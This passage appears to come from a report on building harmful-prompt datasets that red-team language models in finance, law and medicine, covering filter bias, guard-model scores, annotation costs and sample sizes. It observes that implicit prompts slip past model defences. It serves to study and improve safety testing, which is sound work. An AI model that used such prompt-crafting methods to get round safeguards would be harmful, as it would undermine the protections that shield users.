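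Disagreement is therefore an obstacle to domain-specific datasets, though a detailed marking scheme can reduce it. A team that keeps only the prompts on which all its experts agree, as Hui and colleagues did for TRIDENT, also loses the disputed ones, which are likely to include many subtle cases. There is little direct evidence that builders choose explicit prompts because they are easier to label. The student who preferred "straightforward" harms is one example, but he was choosing prompts from an existing dataset.

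### Automatic filters

Researchers who collect or generate thousands of prompts often use a classifier to pick out the harmful ones. If the classifier recognises explicit harm more reliably than implicit harm, this filtering raises the share of explicitly harmful prompts in the dataset, even if the researchers didn't intend it.

Suppose a team starts with 500 explicit and 500 implicit harmful prompts and applies two filters in turn. Each filter passes 95% of the explicit prompts it receives and 40% of the implicit ones.

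| Stage | Explicit prompts | Implicit prompts | Explicit share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| After one filter | 475 | 200 | 70% |
| After two filters | 451 | 80 | 85% |

Each filter multiplies the ratio of explicit to implicit prompts by 0.95 ÷ 0.40, or about 2.4. The pass rates are invented, and the last row assumes that the second filter removes the same proportion of each type as the first. But two classifiers with similar training would probably miss many of the same prompts. If they made identical decisions, the second would remove nothing more and the explicit share would stay at 70%.

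One interviewee in the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation tool to search existing conversations, then kept only the prompts whose answers the guard model Llama Guard classed as harmful. The first step favours prompts that look harmful. The second may partly offset this, because it favours prompts that get past a model's defences, and implicit prompts are good at that.

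Zheng and colleagues used IBM's classifier Granite Guardian on their explicit prompts. It estimates the probabilities that a prompt is unsafe and that it is safe, which they turn into a score between 0 and 1:

harmfulness = P(unsafe) ÷ (P(unsafe) + P(safe))

The "haircut" request, for example, might get a low score, and the filter would then drop it. Zheng and colleagues avoid part of this problem by scoring the explicit version of each prompt, then using another language model to check whether the implicit version keeps the harmful intent. But the first filter can still remove whole topics that sound harmless. Zheng and colleagues give dyslexia as an example of a less directly harmful concept. Yet a school could fail in its duties to a dyslexic pupil, and a request for help hiding this might sound like ordinary administration.

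They also filter for fluency using *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Garbled text can have high perplexity, but unfamiliar technical terms could raise it too. Their implicit prompts had an average perplexity of 84, compared with 29 for the explicit ones, so a strict limit would remove more of the implicit prompts. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the explicit prompts had already passed a perplexity filter. Do-Not-Answer, which they describe as explicit, scored even higher, at 155.

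Gehrmann and colleagues ran four general guard models on the unsafe inputs from their financial red-teaming events. With its standard settings, the original Llama Guard flagged 7% of them, while ShieldGemma flagged 10%, AEGIS 17%, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 22%. A team that used one of these models to select harmful prompts would have discarded at least 78% of these inputs.

Part of the shortfall arose because the unsafe inputs included off-topic questions and other things these models were never meant to catch. But the models also did poorly on violence, weapons, drugs and similar subjects, which they were supposed to cover. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 94 on its developers' own test, but 34 on these subjects in the financial data. ShieldGemma fell from 83 to 55, and AEGIS from 76 to 58.

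Gehrmann and colleagues then added the financial risks to the models' instructions. ShieldGemma now caught 35% of the unsafe inputs but also flagged 33% of a separate set of ordinary business questions. A looser filter can therefore keep more of the specialist prompts while also letting in many harmless ones, which somebody has to remove by hand.

Not all newer guard models have this weakness. Yu and colleagues tested several on their Chinese dataset, which contains many implicit prompts, and on a Chinese translation of the general test set WildGuardTest. Llama Guard 3 scored 77 on the general set and 45 on theirs. The larger version of Qwen3Guard, in its strict setting, scored 73 on the general set and 77 on theirs. In its loose setting it scored only 52 on their dataset, so performance depends on the threshold as well as the model.

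Yu and colleagues also used language models to correct the labels in their own dataset. Four models voted on whether each item was safe, and a fifth decided ties. Unlike a filter that deletes prompts, this procedure can leave an implicit prompt in the dataset with the label "safe" if most of the models miss the harm. A guard model trained on the data would then learn to let such requests through.

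None of these tests gives separate pass rates for explicit and implicit versions of the same requests, which would be needed to support the example in the table. But they make it likely that a careless choice of filter removes many specialist prompts. The number of datasets that have lost prompts this way is unknown, because the interviews don't include a count of people who use filters.

### Prompts that stay private

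Many developers use private data for their safety tests, and some of it may include good domain-specific prompts. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues chose interviews partly because companies often red-team in confidential settings that outside researchers could not observe. Academic teams also tend to keep their projects confidential until they publish.

One reason to restrict access is that the prompts could be misused. Choi and colleagues planned to let people download the sensitive parts of ExpGuard's data from Hugging Face only after accepting rules on responsible use. Yu and colleagues promise clear usage policies and prohibit commercial use. These mild restrictions still let other researchers work with the data. Zheng and colleagues released their implicit prompts on GitHub. Fear of misuse is a poor explanation for the shortage of implicit prompts in particular, because the public datasets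 already contain many requests about bombs and other weapons.

Researchers who work with harmful content can lose access to the models they use. One PhD student told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that OpenAI had cut off the student's laboratory from its models. The laboratory had been generating and evaluating harmful content for a red-teaming study, and OpenAI's systems flagged this as a violation of its terms. A company that tests its own models doesn't face that risk.

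Client confidentiality is a stronger reason for secrecy in professional fields. Gehrmann and colleagues explain that financial firms hold personal documents, such as passports and birth certificates, and information about companies that could move share prices if disclosed. Laws restrict how firms can use this information and whom they can show it to. Their list of financial misconduct also includes telling one market participant what another has been asking about. A public log of an investment firm's questions to a chatbot could do that, since the questions might reveal which companies the firm was thinking of buying. Removing the client's name wouldn't help much if a competitor could guess it from the rest of the question.

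Yu and colleagues provide the clearest case of withholding data for privacy. They state that they will not release raw data containing identifiable people or unmoderated offensive material. They also left most of their real users' prompts out of the dataset, but they don't say that privacy was the reason, so only some of the missing data can count as evidence of withholding for privacy.

Invented prompts avoid the privacy problem. Jafari and colleagues wrote all their mental-health prompts themselves, without using any real person's data, and released them with the models' answers and the psychiatrists' scores. A hospital that wanted to publish its patients' questions would first have to remove everything that could identify the patients, which might include the medical history that makes a question dangerous.

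## What does it cost to build a set by hand?

Developers have to pay people to write and check invented prompts. Published figures work out to about $7 for each harmful prompt that reviewers only checked, and about $50 for each science question that specialists both wrote and checked. Neither figure covers harmful prompts that practising bankers, doctors or lawyers wrote and reviewed, so anyone who wants that cost has to estimate it from assumptions about pay and time.

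### The work, in order

A team that builds a set by hand has eight jobs to do.

1. Define harm for the field. For TRIDENT, Hui and colleagues took three existing professional codes and had annotators identify the duties in each clause. Not every field has such a code. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes how the company and biosecurity experts first had to work out which information is dangerous and how accurate it must be to cause harm.
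2. Recruit people who know the field, and test them. TRIDENT's annotators had to score at least 90% on 20 multiple-choice questions about professional ethics. Those who failed could study and try again.
3. Write candidate prompts, and more of them than the final set needs, because some will fail the review.
4. Have several people review each candidate independently.
5. Settle disagreements. The reviewers can discuss a disputed prompt, go with the majority or drop it.
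6. Write a reference answer for each prompt, to show what a good model would reply. For a harmful prompt this is usually a refusal with a short explanation.
7. Screen the set for details that are too dangerous to publish.
8. Maintain the set as laws, codes and professional slang change.

Defining harm and recruiting people cost much the same for 100 prompts as for 10,000. Ofcom's estimate for a hypothetical exercise gives an idea of how large these fixed costs can be. A social media company red-teaming a new chatbot for content about eating disorders would need 143 working days of staff time, including 43 to assemble the team, set objectives and develop scenarios. Ofcom expects the cost to fall when a company repeats the exercise.

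The eating disorder specialist accounts for only 33 of the 143 days, and technical staff for 72. The specialist's share is small partly because the company uses a language model to turn its handwritten prompts into 10,000 variants, and automatic classifiers to judge the answers. If people did this work, most of the extra days would go to someone who knows the subject.

### A cost formula

The cost of writing and reviewing depends on the number of candidates, the time each one takes and the hourly pay:

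total cost = F + N × (w + r × v) × h

Here F is the fixed costs, N the number of candidate prompts, w the hours it takes to write one, r the number of reviewers, v the hours each reviewer spends on a prompt, and h the hourly pay. To get the cost per usable prompt, the team divides the total by K, the number of prompts it keeps:

cost per usable prompt = total cost ÷ K

Suppose a bank has $10,000 of fixed costs and wants 1,000 candidate prompts. Each takes 15 minutes to write, and three reviewers spend three minutes each on it. At $50 an hour, those 24 minutes of work cost $20 per candidate, so the total is $30,000. Each usable prompt would cost $30 if every candidate passed review, or $50 if only 600 did.

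The number of prompts kept can matter more than anything else in the formula. Building *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for programs that write code, cost $1,224 in language model fees, excluding expert pay. That is $1.17 for each of the 1,046 candidates scored, but $8.16 for each of the 150 in the final set.

A strict rule for settling disagreements between reviewers also raises the cost per usable prompt. Suppose three reviewers each independently accept 90% of the candidate prompts. All three will accept 73% of them (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), while at least two will accept 97%. Requiring unanimity therefore costs a third more per usable prompt than requiring a majority. In practice, the difference is smaller because reviewers tend to have doubts about the same prompts.

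Having a second person check only a sample takes less work. For *DANGERLENS* (2026), a study of dangerous concepts inside language models, one annotator rated all 700 items and another rated 100 of them. That took 800 ratings, whereas three full reviews would have taken 2,100. The sample gives an idea of how often two people agree, but any mistakes in the other 600 items stay in the data.

The formula leaves out possible differences in pay rates between writers and reviewers, the work of writing and reviewing reference answers, and the additional reviewers needed for safety screening. A team can account for each by adding a term of the same form.

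### What TRIDENT cost

Hui and colleagues report that annotation for TRIDENT cost more than $18,000. Language models wrote the candidate prompts, 1,000 each in finance, law and medicine, so that figure includes no pay for writers. It also doesn't appear to include the researchers' time or the cost of running the models.

Three annotators judged whether each prompt clearly broke a rule in the relevant code, and three judged whether the paired reference answer was safe. The same person could review both. Language models had also written the answers, which were screened by an automatic classifier for evasive or misleading content and then checked by a specialist for facts and ethics. The team revised or dropped the answers that failed.

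Because the reviewers had to be unanimous, they kept only 2,635 of the 3,000 candidate prompts. (An appendix gives 2,652, which barely changes the cost.) They rejected 9% of the candidates in finance, 11% in law and 16% in medicine. Hui and colleagues attribute the higher rates in law and medicine to ethical edge cases, where harm was harder to judge. Each of these cases took about as much work to review as a prompt that was kept.

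The $18,000 works out to $6.83 for each of the 2,635 usable prompts. Each prompt and each paired answer needed three judgments, so the reviewers made at least 15,810, or 18,000 if all 3,000 candidates reached the final review. Each judgment therefore cost around $1, or less if the $18,000 also covers the earlier sorting of prompts by clause.

The annotators' qualifications help explain the low price. They needed a bachelor's degree and relevant courses in their field, including professional ethics, but did not have to be doctors, lawyers or chartered financial analysts. Hui and colleagues say they chose this standard so that the work could scale. It is probably good enough for a request to hide losses from clients, which anyone who has studied their profession's code of ethics should recognise as a breach. It is less clear that a graduate would notice a harm that depends on how a trading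 desk or a hospital ward works.

To check realism, reviewers compared only 30 prompts with professional exam questions after every 1,000 examples. Over three rounds, they rated more than 90% of the prompts as comparable. Exam questions test knowledge of the code, so the match is limited evidence that real clients or colleagues would make such requests.

Hui and colleagues don't report hourly pay or the time per judgment. If each judgment took three minutes, all 15,810 would take about 790 hours, and $18,000 would come to about $23 an hour. Three minutes is an assumption, but similar projects report or estimate about two to six minutes per item. For *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, undergraduates needed about 2.5 minutes to check a single exchange and 6 minutes for a longer conversation. For *KoBLEX* (2025), a set of Korean legal questions, the organisers estimated that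 a legal expert would need 2.5 hours to revise 20 items and evaluate 60 others, or just under two minutes per item.

Hiring licensed professionals for the same 790 hours would cost far more, about $40,000 at an assumed $50 an hour or about $119,000 at $150. The review alone would cost $15 to $45 per usable prompt.

Writing the prompts by hand would add 750 hours and between $37,500 and $112,500, if we also assume that a professional needs 15 minutes for each of the 3,000 candidates. Writing and review together would cost $77,000 at the lower rate and $231,000 at the higher one, or $29 to $88 per usable prompt. The estimate still excludes fixed costs and the time to write reference answers.

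The writing time is the least certain part of this estimate. A banker who remembers many cases of misconduct might write ten prompts in an hour and then run out of ideas, so later prompts would take longer or start to resemble the earlier ones.

### Pay and costs in similar projects

Ofcom wrote in 2024 that no firm publicly discloses the full cost of a red-teaming exercise. Many projects, including some on safety, do publish an hourly rate or a price per item. OpenAI had 50 specialists red-team GPT-4 before release, and Anthropic had 324 crowdworkers write nearly 40,000 prompts over eight months. *TukaBench* (2026) tests models in African languages using harmful prompts that native speakers translated or corrected.

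Other figures are only analogues, because the specialists worked on questions that a model is supposed to answer. One example is KoBLEX. Another is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) reports its pay rate. The closest analogue is WMDP, a multiple-choice test presented in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024).

| Project | Safety prompts or analogue | Work | Pay or cost |
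|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 red-teaming, reported by Ofcom | Safety | Specialists tested the model for 10 to 40 hours each | About $100 an hour |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers, reported by Ofcom | Safety | Crowdworkers wrote prompts | $15 to $20 an hour |
| TRIDENT, by Hui and colleagues | Safety | Graduates reviewed prompts and answers | More than $18,000 for 2,635 prompts |
| *TukaBench* | Safety | Native speakers translated prompts and judged answers | $0.50 per prompt, $0.20 per answer |
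| *SafeTutors* | Safety, in teaching | Undergraduates, crowdworkers and doctoral students checked items | $5, $10 and $15 an hour |
| WMDP, by Li and colleagues | Analogue | Specialists wrote and checked questions | More than $200,000 for 4,157 questions |
| GPQA, reported in *Cost-of-Pass* | Analogue | Specialists wrote and checked questions | About $100 an hour |
| *KoBLEX* | Analogue | Legal experts revised and evaluated questions | About $75 for 80 items |

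WMDP works out at $48 per question. A later revision of *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023) gives a lower count of 3,668 questions, which would raise the figure to $55 if the total cost stayed the same. The price is about seven times TRIDENT's, but it covers more work. Academics and consultants first set out how someone might misuse a model in biology, chemistry and computing, and then wrote the questions. At least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The cost per question falls within the estimate of $29 to $88 for a handwritten professional prompt. This gives the estimate some support, although a multiple-choice question with three plausible wrong answers may well take longer to write than a one-sentence request.

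The GPT-4 figures imply between 500 and 2,000 hours of specialist time, or $50,000 to $200,000. OpenAI paid for open-ended testing of one model, not for a set that others could reuse. The same is true of Anthropic's 2023 biology work, which took more than 150 hours with leading biosecurity experts over six months. Anthropic doesn't say what it paid them, but at $100 an hour the total would be more than $15,000, and experts with decades of experience may well charge more.

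The lowest cost figures are for language skills. At TukaBench's rate, translating all of TRIDENT's prompts would cost about $1,300 per language. Adapting the prompts to another country's professional rules would be a separate job for someone who knows those rules, paid at something closer to a lawyer's rate.

Hourly pay in the table ranges from $5 to $100, a factor of 20. The time per item varies even more, because judging a model's answer can take far longer than judging a prompt. For *SciHazard*, PhD candidates took an average of 1.47 hours per sample to judge whether an answer to a harmful scientific request would be practically useful. Each round of quality control took another 0.62 hours. At $50 an hour, one assessment with one round of quality control would cost about $105.

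Testers write the prompts once, but they also have to judge a new set of answers for every model. Judging one model's answers to 385 prompts would cost $77 at TukaBench's rate of $0.20 an answer. At the pace reported in SciHazard, it would take 566 hours and cost about $28,000 at $50 an hour, before any quality control. Most testers therefore use automatic judges. One researcher interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues called human evaluators "really hard to recruit" and said it was impossible to have them at every step. Another had run a competition that produced more than two million interactions, which would take one person 100,000 hours to read at three minutes each.

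### Screening for hazardous content

Harmful prompts in biology and chemistry may themselves contain dangerous information, which those in finance or law rarely do, and the team then has to pay for further checks. Li and colleagues first asked specialists to flag any WMDP question they considered sensitive, and removed those questions immediately. Most concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two additional experts examined every question in these subjects. Outside lawyers then checked that publication would comply with US export controls, which cover technical information as well as goods.

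The chemistry part alone has 408 questions, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so the extra check took at least 816 judgments. At three minutes per judgment and $100 an hour, the check would cost about $4,100, or $10 per question, plus the lawyers' fees. A careful reader might need much longer than three minutes, since the danger may lie in what a question adds to information already public.

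Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions from their public dataset because they contained sensitive information. At the average price of $48 each, these questions cost almost $6,000. The team still used them as a private test, on which two models scored about as well as on the public questions. Other teams could also keep their most sensitive prompts for a private test.

Secrecy also adds costs, however. Anthropic built a secure interface for its biosecurity experts and stresses that such work needs trusted partners and strong information security. These costs are mostly fixed, so they are a greater burden for a university team with 200 prompts than for a large developer.

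### How many prompts are enough?

The budget also depends on how precise the attack success rate (ASR) has to be. If the prompts are a random sample of the requests that a tester cares about, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the ASR as a fraction and n is the number of prompts. The margin is widest when p is 0.5. With 50 prompts and an ASR of 50%, the margin is about 14 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 36% and 64%. The table shows how the margin falls as the set grows, and what the prompts would cost at TRIDENT's price for review and at WMDP's price for writing and review.

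| Prompts | Margin at an ASR of 50% | Cost at $6.83 per prompt | Cost at $48 per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 points | $340 | $2,400 |
| 100 | 10 points | $680 | $4,800 |
| 385 | 5 points | $2,600 | $18,500 |
| 1,540 | 2.5 points | $10,500 | $74,000 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. Comparing two models with the same precision takes more prompts than measuring one. If both models have an ASR near 50% on separate samples of 385 prompts, the margin for the difference is about 7 points. Giving both models the same prompts usually narrows that margin, since a prompt that is easy for one model to refuse tends to be easy for the other.

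Developers often hope for an ASR close to zero, but the formula doesn't work there. If a model gave no harmful answers to 50 prompts, the formula would give a margin of zero, even though 50 prompts are too few to rule out harmful answers. A common rule of thumb is that after n prompts with no harmful answers, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ n, which is 6% for 50 prompts and 0.8% for 385. A bank's chatbot that receives 10,000 harmful requests a year could therefore pass the 50-prompt test and still be expected to give up to 600 harmful answers.

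These numbers apply to one category of harm in one field. If a tester wants a separate result for each of ten categories in each of three fields (finance, law and medicine), the set needs 30 times as many prompts. With 50 prompts per category, the set has 1,500 prompts and would cost about $10,000 at TRIDENT's price or $72,000 at WMDP's. With 385 per category, it has 11,550 prompts, and the cost rises to $79,000 at TRIDENT's price or $555,000 at WMDP's.

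TRIDENT has enough prompts to measure a model's ASR precisely in each field, but not on each rule. Each field has between 837 and 911 prompts, which would give a margin of a little over 3 points. But Hui and colleagues cover more than 80 principles, so each has about 33 prompts on average, and the margin rises to 17 points. The average is 93 prompts for the nine principles in the medical code and around 18 for the roughly 50 rules in the legal code. A tester could say fairly precisely how a model does on legal ethics in general, but not on a single topic such as conflicts of interest.

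The arithmetic also assumes that prompts are independent, but prompts by the same writer about the same rule often aren't. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of similar items in a group and ρ is the correlation between their results. With groups of 15 and a correlation of 0.2, which is only a guess, the divisor is 3.8. A set of 385 prompts would then be equivalent to about 101 independent ones, with a margin of error of 10 points instead of 5. Paying more people to write fewer prompts each would help, but it would raise recruitment costs.

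### Maintenance

A set can stay in use for years. The *Beam Model Technical Report* includes results on all 408 of WMDP's chemistry questions, two years after their release. Long use spreads the original cost over many tests, but some of the prompts will eventually need replacing.

If the owners of a set the size of TRIDENT replaced a fifth of it every year, they would need 527 new prompts each time. These would cost about $3,600 if the owners only paid for review at TRIDENT's price, or $25,000 at WMDP's price. After five years, they would have paid for the whole set a second time. They would also have to find reviewers again each year, because annotators hired for one project move on to other work.

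Good records make some of this cheaper. Hui and colleagues linked every prompt to the clause it breaks, so if the CFA Institute rewrote one of its 22 standards, the owners could look up the affected prompts, of which there would be 41 on average. Making six judgments about each prompt and its reference answer would take about 12 hours at three minutes per judgment, and cost between $600 and $1,800 at the professional rates assumed earlier. Without the links, somebody would have to reread all 911 financial prompts to find the outdated ones.

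Changes in language are harder to track because no institute announces them. Ofcom gives the example of communities that discuss self-harm, whose vocabulary keeps evolving. A specialist who still works in the field would pick up new terms on the job, which is a reason to keep a few practitioners on a small retainer instead of hiring a large group once.

### The strain on writers and reviewers

Writing and reading harmful prompts can be upsetting. According to Ofcom, Anthropic has said that the prompts from its red-teaming can cause offence and anxiety even without the models' answers. The native speakers who worked on *TukaBench* saw requests for violent, illegal, deceptive and sexually explicit content.

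Employers have tried several ways to reduce the strain of working with harmful material. Anthropic set up online spaces where its red-teamers could ask questions and talk about other things. Snap (the company behind Snapchat) and the security firm HackerOne blurred harmful images until the reviewer chose to see them. The TukaBench team stayed available on Slack so that annotators could raise concerns about particular prompts. The instructions for *DANGERLENS* warned annotators about the material and let them take breaks or skip items.

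Letting reviewers take breaks and skip items adds a little to the cost. If breaks take up a tenth of paid time, the same number of judgments needs 11% more paid hours. Each skipped item needs another reviewer. Skipped items are also likely to be the worst ones, so the reviewers who accept them read more than their share of the worst material.

The strain probably varies between fields. A banker who reviews requests to disguise losses will see little distressing material, whereas a psychiatrist who reviews prompts about suicide may see a lot. Fatigue affects both. An Ofcom interviewee said that red-teamers often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours of reviewing. If that held for TRIDENT, its 790 hours of review would need about 40 people, or 13 in each field. Hui and colleagues mention ten legal annotators. If those ten did all the legal reviews at three minutes per review, each person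 spent nearly 27 hours on them.

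## How far can language models replace expert writers?

A language model can write prompts for more than 20 hours without a break, at a few cents each. ExpGuard and StealthGraph both used models for almost all of the writing and got fluent prompts on professional subjects. Models are less reliable at choosing which harms to cover and at deciding whether a prompt is harmful. Even a small share of wrong labels can triple the attack success rate (ASR) that a test reports.

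### ExpGuard: prompts from Wikipedia terms

Choi and colleagues took their technical terms from Wikipedia so that other teams could repeat the process in other fields. A program started at the main category pages for finance, healthcare and law, followed every subcategory and collected 765,800 page titles. They report that collecting 1,000 terms takes about 10 seconds, so one processor thread could collect all the titles in a little over two hours.

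Most of the titles were of no use, so the team first removed people, organisations, companies and places using Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia that records what kind of thing each page describes. OpenAI's GPT-4o model then picked out terms that belonged to the field and could appear in a harmful request. Finally, three annotators voted on each remaining term, and the team kept those with at least two votes. Choi and colleagues don't mention whether the annotators had any professional background. The final list had 2,646 terms, about one in 290 of the original titles.

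For each term, GPT-4o received the summary of its Wikipedia article and wrote short and long prompts, some harmful and some legitimate. Without the legitimate ones, a guard model trained on the data might learn to block every mention of a sensitive term. GPT-4o also received sample prompts and a list of 100 stock phrasings to vary the wording.

Three models from different companies (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max) then labelled the prompts. Each model wrote out its reasoning and either chose one of 13 harm categories or marked the prompt as harmless. A prompt stayed in the set only if at least two models chose the same label. All three agreed on 64.3% of the prompts, and two agreed on another 30.9%. The team discarded the remaining 4.8%, along with near-duplicates and any prompt whose label contradicted GPT-4o's purpose in writing it.

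| Stage | Finance | Healthcare | Law | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page titles | 610,548 | 42,887 | 112,365 | 765,800 |
| Terms after filtering and voting | 989 | 1,012 | 645 | 2,646 |
| Prompts written | 9,890 | 10,120 | 6,450 | 26,460 |
| Prompts left after the models' vote | 9,695 | 9,281 | 6,217 | 25,193 |
| Prompts left after removing near-duplicates | 9,068 | 7,712 | 5,402 | 22,182 |
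| Harmful prompts among these | 5,161 | 4,022 | 2,842 | 12,025 |

The test set contains 2,275 of the final prompts, but experts checked only the 964 on finance. Three bank employees, all co-authors of the paper, labelled each of these prompts alone and then compared their decisions. Their majority label replaced the models' label if the two differed. The 771 medical and 540 legal prompts have only the models' labels, because the team lacked the resources for more expert review.

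The models' labels for the financial prompts closely matched the experts', with an agreement of 0.89 after correction for chance. If about half of the prompts were harmful, the bankers changed 5% or 6% of the labels, or roughly 53 prompts. However, the bankers could see the models' label as they decided, and people tend to accept a suggested answer, so the true agreement may be lower. Choi and colleagues also don't report how often the three bankers disagreed with one another.

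They argue that this result also supports the medical and legal labels. But the bankers checked the field in which the three labelling models agreed most often. The models were unanimous on 76% of the financial prompts, 69% of the legal ones and 50% of the medical ones. Some of the medical disputes were probably about which category of harm applied, not whether the prompt was harmful, but nobody can tell how many without a doctor's review.

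### StealthGraph: prompts from linked concepts

Zheng and colleagues also used Wikidata to find subjects. It links concepts through relations such as "subclass of" and "part of". They chose a few starting concepts for each field, and a program followed the links for up to three steps. The starting concepts for medicine were "medicine", "disease" and "medication". Three steps from "disease" might lead through "infectious disease" and "viral disease" to a particular illness.

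This method also finds many obscure concepts, so the team kept only those with articles in enough Wikipedia language editions. A medical concept needed articles in more than 80 languages. The threshold was 25 for law and education and 20 for finance.

For each concept that passed, a language model received background information from Wikidata and examples from ten general categories of harm, such as fraud, privacy violations and physical harm. It wrote two prompts per category, or 20 per concept, so 500 concepts would give 10,000 candidates. Automatic filters removed any prompt with a harmfulness score below 0.9 or a perplexity above 40. Language models also checked the prompts, and the team later reworded some to be less explicit.

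Giving the model background information from Wikidata made its prompts more varied. Zheng and colleagues scored how much of each prompt's wording recurred in the others, and the score fell from 39 without Wikidata to 33 with it.

### The cost of machine-written prompts

Zheng and colleagues estimate that StealthGraph uses about 17,500 input tokens to produce each prompt. A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than an English word, so this is roughly 13,000 words of input for a request of one or two sentences. Three other automated methods in the same comparison used 4,400 to 14,200 tokens.

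Even so, 17,500 tokens cost only about 5 cents, assuming a provider charges $3 per million input tokens. The table compares this with the cost of human work on 10,000 prompts, assuming as before that professionals earn $50 an hour and take 15 minutes to write a prompt and three minutes to review one.

| Work on 10,000 prompts | Cost |
|---|---|
| A language model writes them | $525 |
| Professionals write them | $125,000 |
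| Three professionals review every prompt | $75,000 |
| Three professionals review a random 300 | $2,250 |

The $525 excludes the cost of the text the models write and of any candidates the filters reject. If only one candidate in ten passed the filters, 10,000 usable prompts would cost $5,250, still far less than paying people to write them. Choi and colleagues also say their method is much cheaper than hiring experts to write prompts on a large scale, although they don't publish a cost figure.

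A team that uses a model to write its prompts saves most of the writing cost. But having experts review every prompt, as Hui and colleagues did with the machine-written prompts in TRIDENT, is still expensive.

### The bias towards well-known concepts

The popularity threshold in StealthGraph removes noise, but it also removes many specialist terms, because technical terms tend to have articles in fewer languages than everyday ones. This process could produce the "haircut" request only if the financial meaning of "haircut" had articles in more than 20 languages. The examples that Zheng and colleagues print include "boarding school", "right to food" and "personal finance", which most adults understand. A harmful prompt about boarding schools concerns education, but it may not test knowledge that only a teacher would have.

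The threshold is easy to lower, and Zheng and colleagues point out that users can adapt it to their needs. But a lower threshold would let some of the noise back in, and someone who knows the field would have to sort the useful specialist concepts from the merely obscure ones.

ExpGuard has no popularity threshold, and its subjects include haircuts. But GPT-4o was instructed to keep only universally used terms and leave out those tied to a particular country or region. This makes sense for a dataset with users in many countries, but it is a serious loss in law and finance, where many duties come from national rules. The filter would probably exclude American 401(k) pension plans and British individual savings accounts, which advisers in those countries deal with every day.

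### Knowledge that encyclopedias lack

Practitioners also have *tacit knowledge*, which they use in their work but rarely write down. An encyclopedia can define a haircut on collateral and explain why lenders apply one, but it is unlikely to record which checks busy colleagues tend to skip or how a trader under pressure would phrase a dubious request to an assistant. These details often determine whether a prompt sounds like something a professional would type.

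GPT-4o could also draw on its training, which covers far more than Wikipedia, so using Wikipedia as the source loses less than it might seem. But a model can't easily learn what nobody has written down. Choi and colleagues accept that their generated prompts may not be as varied and unpredictable as real users' questions, and they suggest collecting and labelling real questions in future.

They also give some indirect evidence on how human and machine writing compare. When they retrained their guard model without the machine-written specialist prompts, its F1 score on their specialist test fell from 93 to 85, while its average on public tests hardly changed. When they instead removed the human-written general data, the public average fell from 86 to 81 and the specialist score stayed the same. Each kind of data helped most on tests that resembled it. Because the two kinds of data differed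 in both subject and author, the experiment cannot show whether prompts by bankers would have worked better than prompts by GPT-4o.

Text from a model can also carry that model's style. When Choi and colleagues used a stronger model to write the example answers in their training data, their guard model got better at judging answers in their specialist test, but its average on public tests fell from 79 to 74. They suggest this happened because many public tests contain answers from older or smaller models, whose style is closer to the original writer's. If so, a guard model's score depends partly on whether it was trained on similar writing.

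Yu and colleagues reduced their reliance on encyclopedias by starting from text that people had written online. They used a model to expand their keyword list to about 2,480, and the search returned about 480,000 texts. A model instructed to change as little as possible then turned a selection of these texts into 59,520 prompts. The team also generated 109,312 variants of real users' prompts.

More than five experts with PhDs in cybersecurity, computational linguistics and legal compliance wrote the labelling standard. They spent their time defining harm, and much of the realism came from the users' own words. A bank could do the same with questions from its staff. It would have to keep the prompts private but could use them to test its own chatbot.

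### The mix of harms

A pipeline's design also determines which harms appear in the dataset and how often. Fraud and deception account for 76% of ExpGuard's harmful financial prompts. In StealthGraph, fraud makes up only 10% of the financial prompts, slightly more than sexual content (8%).

StealthGraph's prompts are spread evenly across categories because the model writes the same number for each one, whether or not the category suits the field, and the filters change the proportions only slightly. ExpGuard's categories depend more on what GPT-4o produced when given text about a term. Neither distribution comes from a count of what bank staff or customers ask, so neither is a good guide to how common a harm is.

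The share of fraud prompts in a test set affects the overall ASR. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20% of fraud prompts and 2% of all others. Its ASR would be about 16% on a set with ExpGuard's share of fraud and about 4% on a set with StealthGraph's. A tester can avoid the problem by reporting each category separately, or by weighting the categories to match the requests a real service receives.

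Another gap in ExpGuard's 13 categories is that none covers a breach of professional duty as such. Fraud and criminal planning together make up 97% of its harmful financial prompts and 91% of its harmful legal prompts. A lawyer's undisclosed conflict of interest, which is central to TRIDENT's legal prompts, does not clearly fit any of the categories.

The voting rule adds to the difficulty because the team discards any prompt that all three models call harmful but place in different categories. A question about hiding a drug's side effects from trial patients could count as deception, misinformation or criminal planning, so it might be discarded. The vote removed 8% of the medical prompts, compared with 2% of the financial ones.

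### General models as judges of specialist harm

ExpGuard's vote can remove subtle specialist prompts in the same way as the automatic filters discussed earlier. If at least two of the labelling models mark a prompt as harmless when GPT-4o wrote it to be harmful, the team deletes it because of the mismatch. Choi and colleagues don't give a separate count of these deletions.

They chose models from three developers to reduce the risk that all three would misread the same term. Suppose each model wrongly decides whether a prompt is harmful in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, at least two of them will be wrong about 2.8% of the time:

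3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If the models always make the same mistakes, voting leaves the error rate at 10%. The actual rate is probably somewhere between that and the rate for models that make mistakes independently, because different developers train their models on much of the same public text.

Models can also mislabel a legitimate question as harmful. One of ExpGuard's harmful examples concerns arbitrage betting, which means betting on every outcome of an event with different bookmakers to profit from the differences in their odds. According to the accompanying explanation, this isn't always illegal, but many betting platforms forbid it. Under the bankers' rule, which required a clear attempt to break or get around the law, a plain question about arbitrage betting should be safe.

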